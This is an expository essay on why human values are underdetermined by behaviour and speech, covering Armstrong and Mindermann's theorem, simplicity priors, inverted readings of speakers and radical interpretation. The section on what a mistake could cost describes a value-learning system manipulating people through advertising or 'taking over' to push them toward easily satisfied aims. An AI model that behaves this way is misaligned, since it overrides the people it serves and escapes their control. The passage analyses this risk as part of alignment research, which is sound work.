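# How error, lying and strategic speech leave human values underdetermined by what people say

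## Learning values from what people do, and why the result is not unique

Value learning means inferring what a person wants or values from evidence about them, so that a system can act on it. The evidence may be what people do, what they choose when offered options, or what they say. Most of the interest comes from artificial intelligence, where objectives written by hand have often worked badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which a learning program got a high score by crashing round in circles and never finished the course.

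Speech seems the richest of these sources, but it is also the most likely to mislead. People misspeak, believe false things, exaggerate and lie. A system that learns from their words has to allow for this, but it can then reconcile almost any remark with almost any set of values by assuming suitable errors or lies. This is called underdetermination, which means that all the evidence of a given kind fits several incompatible hypotheses equally well. Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Sören Mindermann, of the Vector Institute, proved a result of this sort for behaviour, and the argument about speech is modelled on theirs.

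Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a formal stand-in for values that assigns a number to how good each action is in each situation, and trains a program to collect as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a record of someone's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

Rohin Shah argues in *What is ambitious value learning?* that a program that copied a person's behaviour would at best match that person, whereas one that had learned what people care about could pursue it more capably than they do. For example, a program that copies a weak chess player plays weak chess. To play better on the player's behalf, it must correctly infer that the player was trying to win, which means distinguishing the player's aims from the player's mistakes. Nearly every difficulty described below comes from the need to make this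 distinction.

### Watching people and asking them

Asking people what they want is quicker than inferring it from what they do. In *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix (2024) makes the stronger claim that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment, which means roughly that a system's objectives match people's values even when both the incentives and the surroundings are complicated.

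In economics, a principal-agent problem can arise whenever one party, the principal, hands a task to another, the agent. LaCroix attributes the problem to information rather than to conflicting interests. He cites the economists Laffont and Martimort, who showed that if the agent has no private information, the principal can write a contract that makes the agent do exactly what the principal would have done, however far their interests diverge. Two parties with identical interests can still fail. Suppose the principal picks a number, the agent has to guess it, and both get paid if the guess is right. Neither has any reason to cheat, but the agent will usually guess wrong. Fixing misalignment therefore requires getting information from one party to the other, and more complicated information requires a more capable channel. Natural language is uniquely capable because words combine into phrases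 and phrases into larger phrases, so speakers can be as specific as they need to be.

Behaviour is a poor source of information about values by comparison. LaCroix objects to inverse reinforcement learning on the grounds that many reward functions explain any given stretch of behaviour, that the method falsely assumes people act optimally, and that when the stakes are high, there isn't time to observe enough behaviour.

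These arguments show more convincingly that language is useful than that it is necessary. The contract result concerns information that the agent keeps from the principal. In value learning, the person whom the system serves holds the private information, so the case for necessity depends on the guessing game, which shows only that *some* channel is needed. LaCroix's weaker claim, that language is at least highly valuable for aligning values, seems safe. He also says explicitly that language is not sufficient. In one of the information gaps he lists, a party describes the world as different from what both sides know it to be, and no outsider can check. More talk from the same party would not close that gap.

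### A person as a planner and a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as moving through situations and taking one of a finite number of actions in each. A *policy*, π, specifies the action the person takes in every situation, including situations that never come up. A *reward function*, R, assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of situation and action. A *planner*, p, is the rule, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skill, bias, forgetfulness and false beliefs.

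The human is then a pair (p, R), and the pair is *compatible* with π if p(R) = π. The observer sees only π and has to recover p and R from it, which is a little like learning that two numbers multiply to 12 and trying to work out what they were.

A woman who buys a lottery ticket every week may want money and misjudge the odds. She may instead judge the odds correctly and enjoy gambling. Or she may want to get rid of her money and know that buying tickets will do so over time. Each explanation is a different pairing of a reward function with a planner, and all three predict that she buys the ticket.

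The theorem generalises this. For every policy π and every reward function, there is a planner that maps that reward function to π. The proof uses a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it is given. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. A companion statement, true by definition, is that any planner able to produce the observed policy does so from some reward function.

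Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call the proof trivial, and a reader may feel cheated by it, since a planner that gives the same output for every input hardly deserves the name. But it belongs to a small family of odd pairs that turn out to matter. They single out three and call them degenerate:

- The *indifferent* planner, which produces π from anything, with a reward function that is zero everywhere. The lottery player wants nothing and buys tickets anyway.
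- The *greedy* planner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that pays 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for everything else. She wants precisely to do what she does, down to the last sneeze, and never errs.
- The *anti-greedy* planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the greedy pair's reward function multiplied by −1. She hates everything she does, and picks it unerringly because she hates it.

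The last of these is an instance of a general trick. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that flips the sign of the reward function before applying p. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, because the two minus signs cancel. So for any account of a person, including the true one, another account with the opposite values predicts the same behaviour.

### Three buttons

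Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a simple world with three buttons, B(0), B(1) and X, and one agent, H. The paper gives H's full algorithm. H presses B(0) each turn, but switches to B(1) if an outside observer presses X, and switches back if the observer presses X again. After a large number of turns, H shuts off.

Suppose H runs for ten turns and somebody presses X after the sixth, so H presses B(0) six times and then B(1) four times. What does H want?

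| Reward function | H's total | What X does to H | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point per press of B(0) | 6 | Overrides H's wishes | Leave X alone |
| 1 point per press of B(1) | 4 | Frees H from a constraint | Press X once, at the start |
| 1 point for B(0) before X and for B(1) after it | 10 | Changes what H enjoys | Nothing, since H already does its best |
| Zero for everything | 0 | Changes a habit | Nothing, since nothing matters |
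| −1 point for B(0) before X and for B(1) after it | −10 | Changes what H hates | Stop H from pressing what it presses |

Armstrong proposes the reward functions that total 6, 4 and 10 as the natural candidates. Under these, X might be, respectively, coercive brain surgery, release from annoying social obligations, or a switch that governs which button gives H pleasure. The reward function that totals 10 makes H fully rational and also belongs to the greedy degenerate pair, because it rewards H for exactly what H does. The other two reward functions come from applying the indifferent and anti-greedy pairs to H. All five predict every press, but they imply conflicting instructions for a helper.

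Readers of Armstrong's post objected that H is too simple to have values. One pointed out that a retractable pen also has a button and behaves differently after someone presses it, yet nobody attributes wants to the pen. On this view, the framework does not apply to H. Armstrong replied that H is an example, not a proof, and that many human values, especially unexamined ones, behave rather like H in that they are swayed by influences that may or may not be relevant to what the person values. The reply seems fair as far as it goes, because the theorem does not need H and few people would accept that humans have no values at all.

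### What more data can settle

Most uncertainty about people shrinks with observation. If someone takes the apple over the pear seven times in ten, an observer will learn a good deal more about their taste in fruit by watching seventy more lunches. Armstrong and Mindermann remove this kind of uncertainty by assuming the observer knows the policy perfectly, so further observation can't reduce the uncertainty that remains.

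Specialists have long known of milder ambiguities that also survive unlimited data, and the contrast is instructive. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding a constant, leaves optimal behaviour unchanged. This is harmless, because the ranking of outcomes stays the same. A subtler case goes by the name of shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each situation, and replace the reward r(s, a) for action a in situation s by

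r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β·E[Φ(s′)],

where s′ is the next situation, E means the average over what might happen, and β is the factor by which the person discounts the future. Over a whole course of action the added and subtracted terms cancel one another in a chain. Only Φ of the starting point survives, and that is the same whatever the person does. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the corresponding theorem for "soft-optimal" agents, who choose better actions more often but not always: behaviour identifies the reward function only up to shaping, however rich the data. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) traces this to the fact that such an agent's choices depend only on the differences between actions in each situation. The remedy there is a normalisation constraint, which selects one representative from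 the set of equivalent reward functions. That is a convention, and it makes no discovery about the agent.

Observing behaviour in different environments often helps to identify an agent's reward function. Two reward functions that lead to the same optimal actions in one environment may lead to different ones in another, so an observer who sees optimal behaviour under every possible set of dynamics can tell them apart. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) applies this idea to interacting agents, where the learner's own moves place the other party in different environments. The ambiguity also extends to beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's model of the world as only partly identifiable from behaviour.

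The identification results about rewards, however, all fix the planner in advance by assuming that the person acts optimally, or optimally with some random noise. Under that assumption, the remaining reward functions at least agree about which actions are best in the environment where the person was observed. Once the planner is unknown, the remaining functions include both R and −R, which rank actions in opposite orders, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observing the person in many tasks need not separate them. Assuming random noise is not safe either, because human errors are often systematic. If a man sets his alarm for six but sleeps until eight every day for a year, a method that assumes only random errors will infer that he wants to get up at eight.

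One of Armstrong's commenters suggested inferring people's preferences by watching them learn. In the commenter's example, a small child offered a cricket and a cupcake first eats the cricket and cries, but by the fiftieth round it reliably takes the cupcake and smiles. The child no doubt prefers cupcakes, but concluding this from its behavior requires the premise that people get better with practice at getting what they want. That premise is a claim about the planner, and it is false on the anti-greedy account.

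### Why a preference for simple hypotheses does not help

Scientists face a similar problem with every body of data, since infinitely many curves pass through the same points. They choose the simplest curve, following Occam's razor. Most of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is devoted to showing that the razor does not solve the problem here, because simplicity does not favor a more sensible pair over the one with the indifferent planner or the one with all the minus signs.

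They measure a thing's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. The argument has three steps.

1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy out of it by running p on R, which takes one short instruction. So no compatible pair can have a description much shorter than that of the policy itself.
2. Anyone who has the policy can build each of the degenerate pairs from it with a few more short instructions. "Output this policy whatever the reward" is one. "Pay 1 for what this policy does, otherwise 0" is another, and the greedy planner needs only a loop that looks for the largest number.
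3. So the degenerate pairs sit within a small constant of the shortest description that any compatible pair could have.

If the shortest program for someone's policy were a billion bits long and the extra instructions a few hundred, the degenerate pairs would exceed the theoretical minimum by a few hundred bits in a billion. The indifferent pair has all its complexity in the planner and the greedy pair has all of it in the reward function, but the total hardly changes. The sign-flipped pair (−p, −R) is even easier to construct, because it only adds two minus signs to any sensible pair (p, R), so its description is about as short.

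Changing how simplicity is measured does not obviously solve the problem. A rule that only the planner must be simple favours the greedy pair, and a rule that only the reward function must be simple favours the indifferent one. A rule that both must be about equally complex can be met by using the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest. Counting running time as well as program length looks more promising, because the greedy planner has to run the policy once for every available action. But Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a way to avoid that extra running time if the planner can read the reward function's source code and take a shortcut.

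The theorem that every reward function can be paired with some planner that fits the behaviour is proved outright, and so is the compatibility of the degenerate and sign-flipped pairs. The claims about length are proved only for a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which the handful of operations above add no more than some small number of bits. One can rig a language to break these claims, for instance by letting the single symbol 0 stand for the true planner and reward function and giving every other pair an enormously long name. What makes a language reasonable in general is an open question, but the gap is modest, because the operations are things like a loop and a minus sign, and whoever rigged the language would already need to know the true pair.

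Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, and argue informally, that the sensible pair, the one that matches human judgements about what people want and where they go wrong, is *more* complex than the degenerate ones. Their first reason is that a sensible pair must contain a lot of detail. In experiments on anchoring, an irrelevant number (the last digits of a person's social security number) changed how much people would pay for goods. A sensible planner has to encode how large the effect is, in whom, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people, and within one person depending on the order of the questions, so any particular pair must include many arbitrary choices in addition to the policy. Finally, they note that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple recipe without finding one.

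The conjecture may well be true, but these arguments don't settle it. The sensible pair is complicated, but so is a human policy, so the pair's complexity alone shows little. Suppose the shortest program that produces a person's behaviour derives it from their actual aims and habits of thought. The degenerate pairs, which contain the policy, would then include that same program and be slightly longer than the sensible pair. The sensible pair's extra information doesn't guarantee extra length either. A short statement of the laws of physics covers experiments that nobody ever performs, so it contains more information than the record of events it generates.

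Even a small difference in complexity between (p, R) and (−p, −R) would matter, because the usual simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's weight for each additional bit. If the two minus signs added ten bits, (p, R) would start about a thousand times more probable than (−p, −R), and observing behaviour would never change those odds, since both pairs predict the same behaviour. But the size of the difference depends on the language used to describe the pairs. Engineers switch freely between maximising a reward and minimising a cost, and in a language whose basic instruction was "find the smallest number", the sign-flipped pair could be the shorter one. Nothing about the person being observed determines which language to use.

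One could also insert cancelling minus signs into a theory in physics, but this doesn't worry physicists because both versions give the same predictions, and prediction is what they want. In value learning, somebody takes R out of the pair and maximises it, so its sign matters. Armstrong makes the same distinction in *preferences as an instinctive stance*, where the purpose of ascribing preferences, in his sense, is to satisfy them rather than to improve prediction.

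### What a mistake could cost

To measure the damage, Armstrong and Mindermann draw on work by Everitt and colleagues on systems that see only a corrupted version of their reward. *Regret* is the gap between what a policy achieves under a given reward function and the best that any policy could achieve under it. For any policy a system follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the greatest regret that any policy could incur under any reward function. Every reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour, so observing that behaviour cannot rule out the one under which the policy does this badly.

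Let R be the reward function with the largest gap in value between its best and worst policies, and call that gap D. Switching from R to −R reverses the ranking of policies, so the worst becomes the best. Any policy's shortfall from the best under R and its shortfall under −R therefore add up to D, so at least one of them must be D/2 or more.

This worst-case result guarantees that a disastrous possibility exists but does not establish how likely it is. Hedging still does not solve the problem, because a system that gave R and −R equal credence would expect exactly zero reward from every policy and have no basis for choosing one over another.

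A more insidious failure can occur when a system influences the person whose values it is trying to serve. Armstrong and Mindermann give the mild example of manipulative advertising, where a system shows people advertisements, observes that they buy, and infers that they really like the products. More generally, if a system assigns even a small probability to the hypothesis that people remain rational after it has changed their behaviour, it may do best, by its own estimate, to push them towards some aim that is very easy to satisfy. If the person was less than fully rational to begin with, the system always stands to gain by taking over, because it could at least make them pursue their original aims more efficiently.

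### Normative assumptions

People nonetheless constantly judge what others want and when they are mistaken, and they often agree. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so they must be relying on something besides observation and a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*, meaning an assumption about the reward function or the planner that cannot be derived from observation and that favours some hypotheses about values over others that fit equally well. They compare this to Hume's point that no statement of what ought to be follows from statements of what is. In probabilistic terms, one cannot say how likely a behaviour is, given a set of values, without first assuming how likely each planner is.

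Anchoring illustrates this kind of assumption. Nearly everyone agrees that a person who bids more for chocolate because the number 88 is fresh in their mind has made an error. But a reward function that values paying prices close to one's own social security number would explain the bids just as well. People dismiss that reward function by assumption, not because of anything they observed about the bidder.

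Existing methods make such assumptions, whether or not their designers think about them. One is that people are optimal, and another is that people are optimal apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions would let a system infer the rest from enough data, but it is disputed whether the necessary assumptions are few or obvious.

Even if we could look inside someone's head, we would still need assumptions to infer what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a full house at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win big, and judge from his confident manner that he holds the one hand that beats hers. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites, but she calls either way. Someone who could read her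 algorithm might see whether her estimate is based on the cards or on Bob's behaviour, but only if the parts labelled "cards" and "Bob" really stand for the cards and for Bob, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled. Asking Alice would be simpler, though as Shah remarks of a similar proposal, it assumes that people who may be mistaken in everything they do are not mistaken when they talk about what they want.

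## Carrying the result over from actions to words

Armstrong argues in *Normative assumptions* that we cannot learn human values simply by asking people, because they sometimes lie, mislead or tell less than the full truth. Even when they mean to be honest, biases and inconsistencies make their opinions an unreliable guide to their values. Teaching a system to spot lies from labelled examples passes the problem to whoever labels the examples.

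The complaint that speech is noisy is weaker than the one about behaviour. A thermometer that is often wrong still carries some information about the temperature, and someone who reads it often enough may learn the temperature quite precisely. Behaviour, by contrast, rules out no reward function unless the observer assumes something about the planner. To carry that result over to speech, one has to show that what people say is compatible with every set of values, not only that it is noisy.

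### Whether asking adds anything to watching

Some people doubt that asking is a separate kind of evidence. In *A short dialogue on comparability of values*, a forum post, one speaker claims that a candlelit dinner and a sunset walk must be comparable in value, because one can ask a person to choose between them, and a person who can't choose probably values them about equally. The other speaker asks whether one mile is heavier than one hour. People can't choose there either, but nobody concludes that a mile and an hour weigh the same. One can ask people anything, so being able to ask a question is no evidence that it has an answer.

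The post continues an older discussion in which someone had remarked that an observer can ask humans what they prefer, unlike a simple robot, and so need not rely only on what they do on autopilot. The post's author meant to show that inferring preferences by asking is "also kind of meaningless". A commenter agreed and added that preferences are the choices people make, not what they say, and that asking gives no more information than watching someone make an artificial choice.

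The dialogue refutes the argument it attacks, but it does not show that answers are uninformative when there is something for them to describe. A person who says she would rather have the dinner will often go on to book a table, whereas her views on miles and hours don't lead to any similar action. The commenter is right that speaking is a kind of action, but words can still distinguish between explanations that fit the same choices.

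*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) examined conversations about values or controversial subjects in which people had said which chatbot responses they preferred. It used a language model to sort the reasons in their written feedback into categories that included fluency, factuality, safety, creativity and agreement with the person's values. People explicitly cited agreement with their values in only 11.4% of the feedback, and that share did not rise steadily as the values expressed in the responses diverged more. Someone who saw only the choices, and assumed that people pick the response closest to their own values, would have been wrong about most of those choices.

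So asking people to explain their choices adds information, provided that the explanations are roughly true. But a person who picks an answer because it flatters her politics may well write that she picked it because it was clearly worded, and she may even believe that.

### Readings of a speaker

The extension to speech needs a counterpart to the policy. Let σ specify what a person says in every situation, with silence as one of the options, and including situations that never come up. A *reading* of that person is a complete hypothesis with four parts, (m, b, v, g):

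- m, the *meanings*, gives the conditions under which each sentence is true.
- b, the *beliefs*, gives what the person takes to be the case in each situation.
- v, the *values*, is a reward function of the kind already described.
- g, the *speaking rule*, takes m, b and v and returns the words that the person produces in each situation.

A reading fits if g(m, b, v) = σ. Honesty is one of many speaking rules. An honest speaker says only sentences that are true, according to m, if the world is as b describes it.

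The theorem is that for any speech σ and any meanings m, beliefs b and values v, some speaking rule g produces σ from m, b and v. To prove this, let g return σ whatever its inputs. Speech alone therefore rules out no values, meanings or beliefs.

There seems to be no published version of this result for speech, but it is a direct adaptation of the behavioural theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann come close to covering it, because uttering a sentence is an action and could be on their list of possible actions, alongside pressing a button. The speech version adds m because a sentence, unlike a button press, has a dictionary meaning. That meaning need not tie the sentence to what the speaker values. The proof holds even for an observer with a perfect dictionary, because g need not depend on m.

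Philosophers have worked on a closely related problem since the 1960s, when W. V. Quine imagined a linguist translating a completely unfamiliar language. David Lewis (1974) imagined that we knew every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked how we could use those facts to work out his beliefs, his desires and what his words mean. Donald Davidson argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that an interpreter who starts without detailed knowledge of a speaker's beliefs must work out those beliefs and the meanings of the speaker's words together. As *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains, Davidson allows the interpreter only behavioural facts, while Lewis also allows facts about internal mechanisms.

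Lewis's problem covers every part of a reading, but it does not list the speaking rule separately. He and Davidson both add principles about what speakers are generally like, and these principles do much to constrain the speaking rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* summarizes this literature as concluding that there is no unique, correct way to determine meanings and beliefs.

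Recent mathematical limits on learning meaning from text concern speakers who communicate successfully. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) sets a ceiling on how often a listener can recover what a speaker meant from the utterance alone. In one of its tests, artificial speakers use fifteen symbols to express ten meanings in ten contexts. The languages are designed so that a listener who knows both the symbol and the context can always recover the meaning. Any failure therefore comes from missing context. In the speech theorem, the listener may have all the context and still fail, because they don't know how the speaker uses that context.

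*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) is likewise not about lying. According to the paper, its negative theorem would still apply if an all-knowing oracle could tell the learner about speakers' intentions.

### Ana's tea

Suppose that Ana says "I prefer tea" every morning, and that the only alternative is coffee. Here are five readings that fit.

| Reading | What "tea" means | What Ana believes | What Ana wants | How she speaks | What to bring her |
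|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Tea | She knows which drink is which | Tea | Says what she thinks | Tea |
| Lying | Tea | She knows which drink is which | Coffee | Says the opposite of what she thinks | Coffee |
| Different meaning | Coffee | She knows which drink is which | Coffee | Says what she thinks | Coffee |
| Mistaken | Tea | She takes coffee for tea, and tea for coffee | Coffee | Says what she thinks | Coffee |
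| Reciting | Anything | Anything | Anything | Repeats a formula every morning | No way to tell |

The lying row is the simplest case of an *inverted reading*, which reverses the speaker's values and compensates by treating her as a systematic liar. The reciting row is the speaking rule from the proof.

The four readings with a definite answer are part of a larger pattern. We can give each part of a reading a sign: +1 if it is ordinary and −1 if it is reversed. The word "tea" may mean tea or coffee, Ana may be right about the drinks or mistake each for the other, she may want tea or coffee, and she may say what she thinks or the opposite. She says "I prefer tea" exactly when the four signs multiply to +1, which happens in eight of the sixteen combinations. She wants tea in four of those eight and coffee in the other four, so her remark alone doesn't settle which drink she wants.

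Watching what Ana drinks may not settle which reading of her words is right. If she drinks tea every morning, the honest reading explains this easily, but the other readings can explain it too. The lying Ana may be keeping up a story she once told the aunt who sends the tea. The Ana who means coffee by "tea" asks for "tea", is given tea and is too polite to send it back. The mistaken Ana reaches for the tin marked "tea" before she is awake enough to taste the difference, and the reciting Ana takes whatever is nearest. If she drinks coffee instead, the honest Ana may have run out of tea, or may find coffee hard to resist although she thinks tea is better.

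The observer now has two records, Ana's speech σ and her behaviour π, and needs both g(m, b, v) = σ and p(b, v) = π, where g is her speaking rule and p is her planner, now with her beliefs b written separately. Although v appears in both equations, they don't constrain it, because g and p can vary independently. If g always outputs σ and p always outputs π, whatever their inputs, both equations hold for any v. The inverted reading also fits if it reverses both the planner and the speaking rule, so that Ana praises the drink she dislikes and then drinks it.

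Watching Ana does help an observer who already knows p. If she reliably takes the drink she likes, seeing her choose tea for a week rules out all three readings on which she prefers coffee. The observer can then check her remarks about drinks against her choices to judge how far to trust her remarks about other things.

An argument from the literature on Quine depends on this kind of knowledge. In *Indeterminacy of Translation and Indeterminacy of Belief*, Darmstadter (1974) considered two people who assent to the same sentence but believe different things. Each has what he called an assent mechanism, the arrangement in the brain that turns a person's state into a yes or a no. Different beliefs combined with a different mechanism can produce the same assent, which is a simple case of the speech theorem.

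Darmstadter thought such a case unlikely to last. People predict one another's actions by noting what others assent to and imagining what they themselves would do if they assented to the same things. Two people with different mechanisms would make systematic mistakes about each other and gradually come to use the same one. He conceded that the argument made its conclusion only somewhat probable.

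The argument is reasonable for beliefs because it assumes that a given state of mind generally leads to the same actions in different people. Without that assumption, predicting people's actions correctly is no longer evidence of having interpreted them correctly. Suppose Ana praises tea and drinks it every day. Her neighbours can predict this equally well whether she likes tea or hates it, so they have no failed predictions to learn from.

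Practical systems have had to deal with the same alternatives. *Eliminating deceptions and mistaken belief to infer conversational implicature* describes a dialogue program that tries to work out what people imply. It first has to rule out that the speaker is lying or mistaken. To rule out a mistaken belief, it needs explicit evidence that the speaker believes the contrary. The program could not eliminate any row of Ana's table if it did not already attribute beliefs to the speaker.

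### Simplicity and reusable parts

Occam's razor ought to work better on language than on behaviour, because speakers build sentences from a limited stock of words and use the same word in thousands of them. An interpreter who changes what "tea" means to explain one remark has to apply the new meaning to every other remark about tea, or add an exception that makes the interpretation more complex.

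We can roughly estimate how much the simplicity prior penalizes an exception. Suppose the observer has 1,024 of Ana's statements and wants to claim that one of them was a slip. Specifying which one takes ten bits, because 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024, so the prior makes the hypothesis about a thousand times less probable. If an interpreter posits a new, unrelated error whenever Ana's words are inconvenient, the interpretation soon becomes extremely improbable. This deals with the crudest form of the worry, that an interpreter can explain away any single remark at will.

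The inverted reading needs no exceptions. For any speaking rule g, define −g as the rule that reverses the values before applying g, so that −g(m, b, v) = g(m, b, −v). The reading (m, b, −v, −g) then produces exactly the same speech as (m, b, v, g). A speaker who follows −g reports the weather correctly and uses every word in its ordinary sense, but always talks about her wants as if they were the opposite. The single instruction to reverse the values covers all 1,024 statements and would cover a million more. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that a pair and its negation differ in length by no more than a small constant therefore applies to readings almost unchanged.

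The reciting reading is also simple to specify. Like the indifferent pair for behaviour, it needs only a description of the record and an instruction to ignore everything else.

Grammar may obstruct a reading that inverts meanings throughout a language. If "hot" becomes "not hot" and "sweet" becomes "not sweet", then "the tea is hot and sweet" becomes "the tea is not hot and not sweet". But the opposite of the original sentence is that the tea is not hot *or* not sweet.

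The philosopher Gerald Massey found the general method, which Henry Jackman describes in *Indeterminacy and Assertion*. Massey's "dual manual" translates every predicate as its complement and swaps "and" with "or", "all" with "some", "necessarily" with "possibly" and "yes" with "no". This turns each sentence into its contradictory. For example, "All rabbits are vegetarians" becomes "Some rabbits are non-vegetarians". The manual then treats assertions as denials, so it interprets a speaker we would ordinarily take to assert that all rabbits are vegetarians as denying that some rabbits are not, which is equivalent.

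Massey's manual reverses meanings and speech acts together but leaves beliefs and values unchanged, so by itself it would not mislead anyone about Ana's breakfast. It matters here because a handful of rules extend the reversal to the whole grammar, without a list of special cases. Requiring sentences to get their meanings from reusable parts therefore does not rule it out.

Other philosophers disputed whether the manuals worked. Hitchcock (1992), in *Discussion*, defended them against objections from Robert Kirk. Jackman raises a deeper objection by comparing the dual manual to a description of two chess players as both trying to lose a game that the checkmated player wins. The description fits every move they make, but Jackman denies that it describes a different activity, because winning is what players generally try to do, and the word has no content without that connection. He argues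 that we likewise understand truth through the practice of asserting things, so a community that only ever denies falsehoods is not a real alternative.

Jackman also examines Massey's examples. Massey had claimed that the Walbiri people of central Australia speak an upside-down version of their language during initiation rites, swapping every expression with its opposite. Jackman found no sign in the source Massey cited that speakers swapped connectives or turned assertion into denial. He adds that a complete inversion would have been indistinguishable from ordinary Walbiri, and so would not have worked as a special language. He accepts that a liar, unlike someone being ironic, will defend a statement when challenged, but argues that a practice in which everyone always lied, and everyone knew it, would be unworkable.

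If Jackman's point about winning holds for wanting too, it rules out the most extreme inversion. On that view, it makes no sense to say that Ana dislikes everything she seeks, asks for and defends, because wanting is whatever generally guides a person in doing those things. This may well be right, but it is a claim about what wanting is, and we could not have learned it from any record of Ana's speech. It also does not rule out local inversions. Somebody can pursue most of what she wants openly and still lie consistently about one subject, such as whether she wants children. Most of her remarks are honest and still fix what her words mean, and a single additional rule describes the lie.

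*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) shows how an interpreter who knows the speaking rule can recover, from the probabilities of texts alone, which sentences follow from which. The result covers imaginary speakers who choose at random among true sentences, and more realistic ones who try to be informative and brief. But suppose an interpreter applies the rule for truthful speakers to speakers who utter only falsehoods. Whenever "the tea is hot" is false, "the tea is hot and sweet" is false too, so these speakers can use the longer sentence whenever they can use the shorter one. To an interpreter who believes them, the shorter sentence seems to imply the longer one, so "and" looks like a word for "or". The interpreter would arrive at one of Massey's swaps and find nothing wrong with it.

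### Forbidding error

Every bad reading so far involves a lie, a mistake or a trick with the speaking rule, so one might try to forbid these by requiring that Ana's beliefs be true and that she say only what she believes. This rules out the inverted and mistaken readings, and the one on which she recites without regard to truth.

Unfortunately, we can still assign any meanings to Ana's sentences. We could take every sentence to mean something trivially true, such as that everything is identical with itself. Ana would then always speak the truth and never make a mistake, but her sentences would have nothing to do with drinks and would be compatible with any values. This reading even respects the structure of language, because we can give each word a meaning that makes every sentence trivially true.

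Requiring meanings to be informative doesn't solve the problem, because each sentence could mean that the current situation is of the kind in which Ana says it. If she says "I prefer tea" every morning and at no other time, the sentence means that it is morning. That is true whenever she says it and false the rest of the day, so it isn't trivial, but it has no bearing on what she wants. This parallels the greedy pair for behaviour, which rewards people for exactly what they do. Simplicity counts somewhat against this interpretation, because it needs a separate entry for each sentence and so makes poor use of reusable words. But simplicity is no objection to the interpretation that makes every sentence trivially true, which is about as simple as a theory of meaning can be.

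The same gap affects the principle of *charity*, by which an interpreter should prefer readings that make the speaker mostly right and reasonable. In *Charity and Error-Theoretic Nominalism*, Båve looks for a version of the principle strong enough to conflict with the view that ordinary talk about numbers and other abstract objects is false. He concludes that, under such a version, an interpretation would be acceptable only if, for every expression, a high enough proportion of the accepted sentences containing it came out true. The trivial reading meets this condition because it makes all of those sentences true. Counting truths is therefore not enough to distinguish a good interpretation from a trivial one, and the principle would also need an assumption about *which* truths people are likely to utter.

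Hilary Putnam used mathematical logic to argue a related point, that one can make a consistent set of sentences true by reassigning what its words refer to. One reply is that words get their meaning from the speaker's thoughts, so an interpreter should start with those. Lewis accepted, as *Lewis on Indeterminacy and Meaning Constraints* reports, that the content of beliefs and desires settles how to interpret language. But he saw that the interpreter still has to explain what fixes that content, and in value learning the desires were unknown to begin with.

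### Repetition and reliability

An observer with limited evidence will want to know how probable each reading is, as well as which readings fit. A small model shows the conditions under which Ana's statements count as evidence.

Let r be the chance that a statement of Ana's matches her actual preference, and assume that r is the same whichever drink she prefers. Before she speaks, tea and coffee are equally likely. If r were known and she wanted tea, the chance of n statements in a row in favour of tea would be rⁿ. If she wanted coffee, it would be (1 − r)ⁿ. An observer who does not know r has to average over the possibilities, using a prior density f(r) that says how plausible each value is. The odds in favour of tea are then

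∫ rⁿ f(r) dr ÷ ∫ (1 − r)ⁿ f(r) dr, with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

If f is symmetric about one half, every degree of honesty has an equally plausible degree of dishonesty, so the two integrals are equal and the odds stay at 1 to 1 for any n. This also holds if Ana sometimes says tea and sometimes coffee, because swapping r with 1 − r still turns each integral into the other.

The prior f(r) = 2r gives more weight to higher values of r. The upper integral is then 2/(n + 2) and the lower one is 2/((n + 1)(n + 2)), so the odds are n + 1 to 1. The average value of r under this prior is two thirds, but an observer who *knew* that r was two thirds would double the odds with each statement. A third prior, f(r) = ½ + r, favours honesty less strongly and gives odds of 3n + 4 to n + 4.

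| Statements for tea | Symmetric prior | Density ½ + r | Density 2r | r known to be 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 9 | 1 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 512 to 1 |
| 99 | 1 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 | 100 to 1 | about 6 × 10²⁹ to 1 |

After a single statement, the odds are the same whether the observer knows that r is two thirds or only expects it to be, but they diverge quickly as statements accumulate. If the observer knows r, each remark is an independent test. If not, a long run of identical remarks may mean that Ana reliably tells the truth or that she reliably doesn't, and each new remark gives less evidence about which. Reaching odds of a thousand to one takes 10 statements when r is known (last column) and 999 when it is not (the column beside it).

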